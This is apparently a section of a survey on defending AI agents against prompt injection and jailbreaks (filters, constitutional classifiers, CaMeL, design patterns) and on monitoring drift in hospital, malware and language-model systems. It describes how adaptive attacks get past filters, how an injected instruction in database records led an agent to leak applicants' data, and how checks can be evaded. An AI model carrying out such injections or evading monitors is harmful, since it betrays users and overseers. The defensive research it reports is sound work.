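In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents pay bills, book hotels and send messages while some of the text they read contains injections. They sorted the tasks by how much the user had left open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open, while a request to do everything on an online to-do list lets the list determine every action. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the task was of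 the to-do-list kind, and in at most 63.9% when it was more precise.

One of the ten defences, a trained filter called PIGuard, stopped every standard attack. When Ma and colleagues adapted the attacks to the defence, 28.0% got through on GPT-4o-mini. The rate was 17.3% for fully specified tasks and 54.2% for tasks that left the action open, because an injection in an open task can pass as ordinary data. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also removed harmless text that the agents needed, and reduced by a quarter to a half the share of harmless tasks completed on every model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

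### Constitutional Classifiers

Filters have done better where the harmful content has a recognisable subject. However someone phrases a request for help with a chemical weapon, a useful answer has to contain the chemistry. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built filters for this purpose:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
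2. Have a language model write requests and answers of every kind on the list, then translate and rephrase them and add known jailbreak techniques.
3. Train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer halfway.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded model, with rewards of up to $15,000 for finding one method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, but the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts unlike those in its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional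 classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the first constitutional classifiers, which judged requests and answers separately. Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the request, so the new version uses a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. This more than halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt but took 50% more compute.

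To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a linear probe in front of the classifier. The probe scores activations that the model already computes while writing its answer. For one mid-sized open model, they estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not raise an alarm. In use, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and a weighted average of both scores determines whether the system refuses.

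The next table compares four versions. An attack counts as a serious hole if it got more than five of the forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Added computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious holes found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
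| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly saves computing, and Anthropic estimates that it needs roughly 1% of the computing used by one of its large models. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of exposing one or none. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own first-generation system.

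Even so, a flag rate of 0.05% is low for a detector that scores every exchange. It comes from a month of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, which the classifiers scored in the background. At that rate, a million exchanges would produce 500 flags. If 100 of the exchanges were jailbreaks and the system flagged them all, one flag in five would be correct, compared with fewer than one in 100 in the earlier port-scanner example.

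The probe also helps with the older problem of two detectors often failing on the same inputs. On saved jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and the probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. This fits Leong's finding that comparing two safety classifiers revealed attacks that one of them had missed. However, people had made the saved attempts against earlier guarded systems, not against this pair.

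None of these tests covered prompt injection, and there is reason to doubt that the results would carry over to it. An attacker might use an injection to make the port's assistant release a container. The assistant properly releases containers dozens of times a day, so no constitution could forbid the action.

### One task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, doesn't try to recognise injections. It builds on Willison's proposal of 2023 to divide an assistant's work between a model that can act and a model that reads untrusted text. Willison illustrates it with a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting. The system proceeds as follows:

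1. A planning model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. If the email says "forward all messages to this account", the second model has no means of doing so, and the planning model never receives the sentence.
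4. The interpreter gives the address the same labels as the email, because the one came from the other.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "send only to trusted recipients". If Bob's address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can refuse or ask the user.

Willison's original design lacked the labels and the policy check, so an attacker could have made the second model return a different address. The message would then have gone to the wrong person even though the plan was sound.

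### What CaMeL costs and which attacks remain

In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. With GPT-5.4-mini, for example, agents completed 52.6% of harmless tasks under CaMeL and 77.2% without a defence.

CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent partly because its planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before that output exists. An ordinary agent can look at the output and then decide what to do with it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a description of the output format to every tool before the agents worked reasonably well. Even with these descriptions, CaMeL lowered the success rate on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two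 strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points, so it may shrink as models get better at planning.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents, in which one agent hands out work to the others. They ran 949 attacks on each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
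| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that succeeded against individual CaMeL agents all exploited the same weakness. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the records from a database in which the experimenters had hidden an instruction. The coordinating agent correctly handled the records as untrusted data, but then pasted a summary of them into its message to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. It sent Julie the summary on Slack, but also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The extended version fixes this weakness by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with an interpreter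 that stops data from entering the instruction channel. This reduced usefulness on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points.

These success rates cover only attacks from a fixed benchmark. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not mean it is immune. They also ran CaMeL without any security policies, so the experiment tested the separation between planning and reading but not the check in step 5. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had helped to design CaMeL.

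Other attacks remain possible even with every part enabled. An injection can still change what a message says, as long as the plan includes a message to that recipient. If the plan contains a choice, an injection can also influence which option is taken. For example, if the port's plan is to send hazardous cargo for inspection and release everything else, a smuggler can get hazardous cargo released just by writing that it is harmless, because the architecture cannot detect the lie.

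The policies are another weak point because someone has to write and update them. If they are too strict, the system keeps asking the user for approval, and Willison worries that tired users will end up approving everything.

### Design patterns and proofs

CaMeL is one of several ways to limit what untrusted text can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns for agents built for a particular job. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects.

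| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Ask for something on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
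| Dual model | A model with tools handles outside data only by reference; another model without tools reads them | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Change the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

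The port could use the map-reduce pattern to list the manifests that mention batteries. A separate model would read each manifest and answer yes or no. A shipper could falsify the answer about its own manifest, as it could by lying in the manifest, but could not affect the answers about other shippers' manifests.

Dongol has proved which designs of this kind keep secrets. The proofs compare an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any secrets that the imaginary one would keep indistinguishable. This standard allows intended disclosures. If the user has told an agent to send a calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection violates the standard if it also obtains a password reset code, but not if it obtains only the calendar, which the attacker could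 have got by asking for a meeting.

The main theorem concerns a "fence", which removes every tool that an injection could call. The agent is secure if the fence is in place before the first untrusted text arrives and stays in place. Dongol shows that removing the tools later can leave time for a leak. At the port, the assistant would have to lose the ability to send messages before opening its first manifest, so it could not reply to the shipper afterwards.

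User approval can replace a fence, but the protection depends on how the approval is worded. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply and the system records that the agent may send one message. An injected command uses that permission to send her private data instead of her reply. If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the command cannot send the private data. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data match the approved text.

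A computer has checked these proofs, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents, but the proofs depend on conditions that a real product may not meet. Every action has to pass through the monitor, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent with its own unmonitored browser. The theorem also covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injection that makes the port's assistant release a container. An agent whose monitor refuses everything counts as secure by this standard, so a buyer has to test usefulness separately.

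### Blocked actions as alarms

A filter's alarm is a suspicion score, such as 0.83 for a particular manifest, while a policy check gives a more definite result. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that a CaMeL policy returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason, for example that a new password did not come from the user. Because the labels record each value's source, the port could log that the assistant had tried to message an unknown address taken from manifest 88213. Staff could then open that manifest and search the shipper's other documents for the same address.

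CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. Each of its rules has an identifier, a description and a severity level, in a style borrowed from the Sigma rules that security teams use to search logs. This would let an operator send violations to its existing alarm system.

A blocked action does not prove an attack, because harmless tasks can also trigger blocks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without injections, both systems blocked the same 17. If every block counted as an alarm, at least 17.5% of harmless tasks would trigger a false alarm. The rate depends on the benchmark's policies and on the small model that wrote the plans, but the cause is general. A policy is violated when untrusted data reach a protected action, and legitimate tasks often require that, as when a user asks an agent to pay a bill whose amount is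 in a file.

Such false alarms are easier to reduce than a classifier's because each block comes with a reason. If 60 blocks in a week involve the same supplier's invoices, the operator can change one rule. However, the change also lets an attacker who can forge those invoices bypass the block.

The opposite problem is that an attack can go unrecorded. In step 3 of the email example, the injected order to forward all messages has no effect because the second model has no tools. The order also violates no policy, so the log of blocked actions stays empty. The system withstands the attack, but its operator doesn't learn that it happened.

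Dongol's fenced agent would be more informative because its model can still attempt a forbidden call, which the monitor then refuses. The plan never included that call, so the attempt is good evidence that the model has departed from the plan. Such attempts should be rare in ordinary work. Designers could perhaps get a similar signal from CaMeL by giving the second model dummy tools that only record their use. The refusals should be hidden from the attacker, because Dongol's proofs treat an attacker who can observe them as stronger.

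CaMeLoT has so far been tested more on unsafe plans than on attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as "get human approval before isolating a computer", and one unsafe plan to break each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. This gap is expected because they chose rules that CaMeL can't naturally express. The experiment shows that CaMeLoT can identify a violation precisely before any damage occurs, but it didn't measure how often CaMeLoT detects injections.

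### Whether to filter, restrict or do both

The argument for architecture starts with persistent attackers. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of injections a failure because an attacker will keep looking for the other 1%. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that filters make attacks harder, since an attacker has to fool two models instead of one. But they doubt that current language models can make general-purpose agents reliably safe, so they prefer agents that do less.

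Supporters of filtering can point to the tasks that agents protected by architecture can no longer do. *CausalArmor* (2026) reports a filter that keeps an agent nearly as useful and nearly as fast on harmless tasks as an undefended one. A filter also needs no policies from the user, and it works with agents that choose each step based on the previous one. Architectural defenses suit those agents poorly. A planning model can't write a program for a to-do list it isn't allowed to read, and Dongol's proofs don't cover agents without a fixed plan. Separating trusted from untrusted text also doesn't help against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

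Architectural defenses differ, however, in how much they reduce a system's usefulness. Ma and colleagues tested two other systems that restrict actions, Progent and ROPE. Progent limits which tools an agent may call, and ROPE requires sensitive values to trace back to the user. Each reduced usefulness by at most 7 points, and even adapted attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time in any category of task. Some of the same researchers designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

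Several authors recommend combining filters with architectural defences. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as a complement to existing defences, and *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) says that agents with fixed plans need further controls. This is the most convincing position because the two layers fail for different reasons. An attacker can get past a filter by finding the right wording, while an architectural policy fails if it lacks the necessary rule.

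The evidence also suggests dividing the work between policies and a filter. At the port, policies would determine whether the assistant may release a container, and no wording could override them. A filter would score the manifests and send the most suspicious to staff, but could not block anything. A false alarm would then mean a few minutes of reading instead of a delayed ship, and the filter might catch some of the injections that the architecture defeats without recording them.

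## Measurements of drift in deployed systems

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose when the drift or attack began and knew the correct answers throughout. The operator of a deployed system has neither advantage. Field evidence comes mainly from hospitals, malware detection and language-model services, though two of the main hospital studies used stored records replayed after the fact, not live monitoring.

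### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

COVID-19 caused a sudden shift in hospital data at a known date. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) replayed 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, between January 2016 and December 2020. A classifier scored the images for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. One monitor tracked the classifier's AUROC. The other, which needed no labels, took 500 images from each of two 30-day periods, a month apart, and ran an MMD test on compressed versions of the images together with the classifier's outputs.

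The AUROC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19. The drift test detected the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, though with a delay. The test gave no early warning of harm, since the AUROC showed none. Radiologists could already see that the images and the mix of patients had changed.

The steady AUROC doesn't rule out a problem. None of the 14 findings was COVID-19, so the classifier could keep recognising pneumonia without indicating that a new disease was causing it. Software extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift in the data can distort such labels too. Averaging can also obscure changes in single findings. When they simulated a change in the share of patients from each site, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for single findings were more sensitive.

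The drift test also missed some changes in the patient population. In other simulations, with 4,000 images in each of the two sets compared, it detected extra patients aged 18 to 35 when they replaced 5% of the sample, but extra patients over 65 only when they replaced 30%. This was partly because younger patients made up only 6% of the total, so the replacement nearly doubled their share, while 62% of patients were already over 65. But the test was better at detecting extra inpatients, the most common type of patient, than extra outpatients, and Kore and colleagues could not explain why. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in the share of men, and with 4,000 it did so only when extra men replaced 40% of the sample. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

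A hospital that pays radiologists to check a sample of cases still needs to monitor its input data. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women a month because that matches its patients. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If the patient mix shifts to 10% men and 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the measured rate stays at 9.2% until the hospital changes its sample. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue for monitoring inputs even where labels are available. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, another study of chest X-rays, addresses the less clear question of what a hospital should do when its inputs have changed but its accuracy has not.

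### Hospital records and retraining after an alarm

A radiologist's report can provide a label soon after a scan, but the label for a model that predicts deaths is available only once the outcome is known. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model that estimates every 24 hours whether a patient on a general ward will die in hospital within two weeks. Their data covered 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. They trained the model on data up to 2018, then simulated daily use from March 2019 onwards, running an MMD test on the model's outputs for the latest 14 days.

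The alarms did not always match what a doctor might expect. The monitor found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage. It did find shifts when another hospital ran fewer BNP and D-dimer blood tests. With these changes, the model's AUROC dropped by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases, and the change in BNP testing lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

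The effect of COVID-19 was harder to detect in these records than in the X-rays. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but the 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Averaging over a longer period can hide a shift that lasts only a few weeks. The detection also didn't require outcome labels; a monitor that relied on them would have lagged by about two weeks, the time it takes to know who survived.

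Subasri and colleagues then let the alarms trigger retraining, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings were a p-value threshold of 1%, 1,000 hospital stays per test, and data from the previous 60 days to allow for late labels. Too much training on the new data made the model forget older patterns. The researchers seem to have chosen these settings by comparing many in the same simulation, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

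The study reports that retraining raised the AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with a model left unchanged. This is hard to believe because an AUROC can't exceed 1.0, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. Yet on test data from 2019 and 2020, the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the disease groups listed. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The study also didn't consider attackers, who could choose when the model retrained if they were able to set off the alarm on purpose.

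The two Canadian studies share several researchers and a hospital group, so they support each other less than independent studies would. Older evidence from elsewhere indicates that changes in record-keeping can cause drift. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) cite research on intensive-care data in which the AUROC of mortality predictions fell suddenly in 2008, when the records system changed.

### What live monitoring caught at the Mayo Clinic

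*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes routine monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. The clinic uses 17 of its own image-processing tools, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024. Software sends alerts about technical failures every day, staff look at charts every week, and each tool gets a full review once a year.

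| Problem | How the team found it | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that maps nerve fibres in the brain stopped running | The weekly count fell to zero | Someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the software no longer sent them to the tool |
| A tool that outlines the prostate stopped running | The weekly count fell to zero | Mayo had changed its computer systems; the team retired the tool because another one did the same job |
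| Staff responded to far more body-composition results than usual | A weekly chart | A new user was responding to the wrong tool's results |
| A tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing | Staff reports, then the annual review | New scanners produced images that were too large or too finely sliced |

None of these was a gradual loss of accuracy. No test in the earlier sections would have detected the first two, because a tool that receives no scans produces no outputs to test. Counting the tool's runs was enough to detect them. Before the team began counting, it was often radiologists who reported missing results, which delayed patients' reports.

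Monitoring worked less well for the arteries, because the failures did harm well before anyone found the cause. Each failure looked different to the staff who reported it, and the running average of failures stayed below 5% while the monthly figure rose through much of 2024. The cause became clear only when the annual review compared failures by scanner. Until then, whenever the tool failed, specialists had to outline the arteries by hand, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. Mayo now keeps the oversized images away from the tool while developing a new model.

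Three of the 17 tools run only three or four times a week. At four scans a week, it would take almost two and a half years to collect 500 images, the number Kore and colleagues used for one side of one comparison. The only practical way to monitor such tools is for people to look at the results. Cook and colleagues give no figures for problems that everyone missed.

### Late labels, formal tests and doctors' reactions

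Mayo's effort is probably not typical. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. In radiology, monitoring often consists of informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

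Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to use formal tests with stated error rates. A hospital would first test whether its data had changed. If so, it would test whether performance had fallen by more than a tolerated amount, and then look for the patients most affected. The researchers prefer this to models that keep learning in use, which can adjust to random fluctuations and make it hard to tell which version produced a given answer.

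Stated error rates would make alarms easier to audit, but they are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold. Dolin and colleagues criticise conformal methods because hospital data are not exchangeable, since patients from the same site or week resemble one another. They acknowledge that this resemblance would also violate their own tests' assumption that records within each period are independent. Seasonal changes, such as the arrival of flu, can also set off these tests.

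The performance test also needs labels. Dolin and colleagues suggest substitutes that arrive sooner, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. But a change in billing rules could then be mistaken for a change in patients' health. Labels are even scarcer when AI works alone. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if no radiologist reads the images, a hospital can no longer audit disagreements between readers, and suggests that radiologists read a random selection.

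Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, advises hospitals to record where predictions differ from actual outcomes, and to check new versions of a model on a fixed set of test cases. The fixed set can reveal a fault in the new version but not a change in patients, because an unchanged model gives the same answers to the same cases however much the hospital around it changes.

Even when labels are perfect, doctors' reactions to a model's predictions complicate the measurement of drift. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* notes that a new algorithm may change medical practice and therefore the data the algorithm receives. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would die without extra care. If doctors act on the warnings and save 20 of them, the records show 20 deaths, and the share of correct warnings appears to fall from 40% to 20%. If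 the hospital then retrained the model on those records, the model would underestimate such patients' risk of dying without extra care. The two Canadian studies could not detect this effect because no doctor saw the predictions.

### Malware, where opponents cause much of the drift

Malware authors change their programs to avoid detection. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, call the result adversarially induced concept drift. They add that harmless files also drift, because new compilers and operating systems change the files that ordinary programmers produce. Three of the researchers work for the security company CrowdStrike, and the article is an argument from experience, not a set of measurements.

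This affects how researchers should test detectors. If a researcher picks test files at random from a collection spanning 2023 to 2025, the training data will contain close relatives of much of the malware in the test, including some that appeared later than the test files. A detector in real use could not have learned from those later files. Training on files from before 2025 and testing on files from 2025 will usually give a lower but more realistic score. Raff and colleagues recommend splitting the data by time for this reason. They also describe a dilemma for companies. Recent files are the most useful for stopping current attacks, but a detector that relies on what recent attacks have in common may do badly once attackers adapt.

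A detector can also pass files to analysts when its confidence is low, instead of classifying them. This limits the damage from unfamiliar malware, and a rise in the share of files passed on is itself a sign of drift. The main drawback is the time analysts need. According to Raff and colleagues, an experienced analyst takes hours to weeks to examine one file in detail, whereas a radiologist takes at most about 16 minutes to read a scan. If a company checked a billion files a day and its detector passed on one in 100,000, analysts would receive 10,000 files a day. Even at one hour each, that is a day's work for 1,250 people. This approach also doesn't catch malware that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence.

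Labels take at least hours to arrive, some never arrive, and experts may disagree about them. Suppose attackers release 1,000 malicious files, a company's detector catches 880, and analysts later discover another 20. The company would record a detection rate of 880/900, or about 98%, although the true rate is 88%. If the attackers then get better at evading both the detector and the analysts, the recorded rate can rise.

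Field data can't correct this error because undetected attacks aren't counted anywhere in it. A company can estimate part of the error by planting its own test files. The hospital studies have the same gap because none of them looked for tampering, so an altered scan that nobody questioned would have been recorded as unaltered.

### Language-model services that change without notice

A language-model service can also drift because the supplier changes the model, even when the customer's questions and the correct answers stay the same. Fixed test prompts work well for detecting this kind of drift, because a lasting change in the answers must come from the supplier's side, but they can't reveal a change in a hospital's patients.

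In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) object that this approach takes thousands of queries, and that the versions were openly different, so the comparison did not test whether a supposedly fixed model had changed. Another monitoring project ran benchmarks on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

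Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method. They send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary between requests, partly because the supplier's computers process different requests together. The method therefore compares the averages from two consecutive runs of 24 hourly samples. It raises an alarm if the difference is both large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

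They monitored 189 endpoints, each one model from one supplier, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The table shows five of the ten suppliers.

| Supplier | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 |
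| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.0 |
| All ten suppliers | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 |

OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes. At the average rate they would have had about six, so this is probably not luck. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay the same. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some suppliers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

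Nobody can say how many of the 37 alarms were false without the suppliers' help. An alarm also does not mean that the answers got worse. In one case, only the text attached to the tokens changed, and the probabilities stayed the same. The method also needs suppliers to reveal probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, did so.

The same group removed that last requirement a few months later in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Their method looks for prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. Even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Three identical replies to one such prompt are weak evidence of a change, because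 an even tie produces them a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts in a set of five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

They checked 53 endpoints in this way every day for 23 days and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Eight endpoints changed, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. One supplier, Together AI, confirmed one of the changes in its public changelog, where it reported redirecting requests for an old Mistral model to a different, larger one. The endpoints and the method differed from those of the earlier study, so this rate does not show that changes are becoming more common.

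Undecided prompts are useful because the model's answers to them are fragile. Some methods for identifying a model instead look for prompts whose answers stay the same after small modifications to the model. These methods can tell one model from another but may not detect that a model has been retrained. A customer who wants to notice every change therefore needs at least a few prompts with fragile answers.

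Some customers doubt whether a service even provides the model it names. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could come from one distribution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to three unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one service, the answers attributed to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models' answers to both mathematics and science questions. A service that passed the test could still be providing a different model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

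Failing a test that compares an API's answers with those of the named model doesn't prove fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists honest reasons for a difference, such as a default system prompt or a penalty on repeated words, which shift all the answers a little. If a supplier secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, a few answers will be ones that the named model would almost never give, and *API-TAIL* tests for those. It detected low rates of substitution with few queries, but in mixtures that the experimenters had made, so the result doesn't show how often suppliers substitute models.

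A supplier that wants to deceive its customers can also adapt to these checks. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a study that tried several of these methods under adversarial conditions and found software checks unreliable against subtle substitutions. A prompt of just the letter "x" is easy to recognise, and the supplier could send it to the original model while sending other prompts to the replacement. Customers can make this harder by using longer prompts that look like their ordinary requests, but these checks cost more.

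## Incident reports and surveys of practitioners

Outside tests can show a customer that a model has changed, but they seldom show why it changed or why its supplier didn't notice sooner. Suppliers sometimes explain this after an incident. The table compares four cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Incident | Kind | First signal | Delay | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three faults in the servers that run Claude | Performance drift caused by software | Complaints from users | About three weeks until an investigation | Separate quality tests for each group of servers |
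| EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Attack, demonstrated by researchers | The researchers' report to Microsoft | Unknown before the report; about four months from report to patch | No route for sending private data out |
| Theft from Binance | Conventional attack that used an AI tool | Internal alert about large transfers | Nine days after the attackers used the tool | Narrower permissions, and an alarm on the tool's actions |
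| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Neither drift nor attack | Anthropic's own discovery | 72 days, and nine more to tell the police | Software that refuses to submit forms |

### Three faults behind Claude's worse answers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some users of its Claude models got worse answers in August and early September 2025. The faults were in the software that runs the models. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 25 August, a wrong setting on other servers made some models produce tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. In the same week, new code triggered a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, which sometimes excluded the most likely next token from consideration.

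Neither the users' questions nor the correct answers had changed, so performance had drifted without a distribution shift. A monitor that compared incoming prompts with reference data would not have detected the drift.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback until late in the month, when they became more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a routine change in how the servers shared work made the routing error much worse. Complaints jumped that day, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

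Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model can produce one bad token and still get a benchmark question right, so the fault doesn't show in the score. The earlier example of the port classifier that tolerates grainy scans illustrates the same problem.

The routing error affected so few requests that it would have been hard to detect anyway. Suppose a test sends 1,000 questions to the whole service, and the model normally gets 80% of them right. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, eight questions would reach the wrong servers. Even if all eight answers were wrong, the score would fall by less than a point, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. Sending 1,000 questions to each group of servers separately would have exposed any large loss of quality on the first day. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests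 continuously on the systems that customers use.

The fault that produced stray characters was the shortest-lived, and engineers withdrew the setting that caused it after eight days. The routing error lasted 30 days before they deployed a fix, which took about two more weeks to reach every platform.

The compiler fault had a longer history, beginning in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. The workaround also happened to hide a deeper fault, which surfaced in August 2025 when the engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause. Patches like this make a system more robust but also make its faults harder to see. Logging each time the workaround took effect might have shown the engineers that an underlying fault remained.

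### EchoLeak and the silent filter

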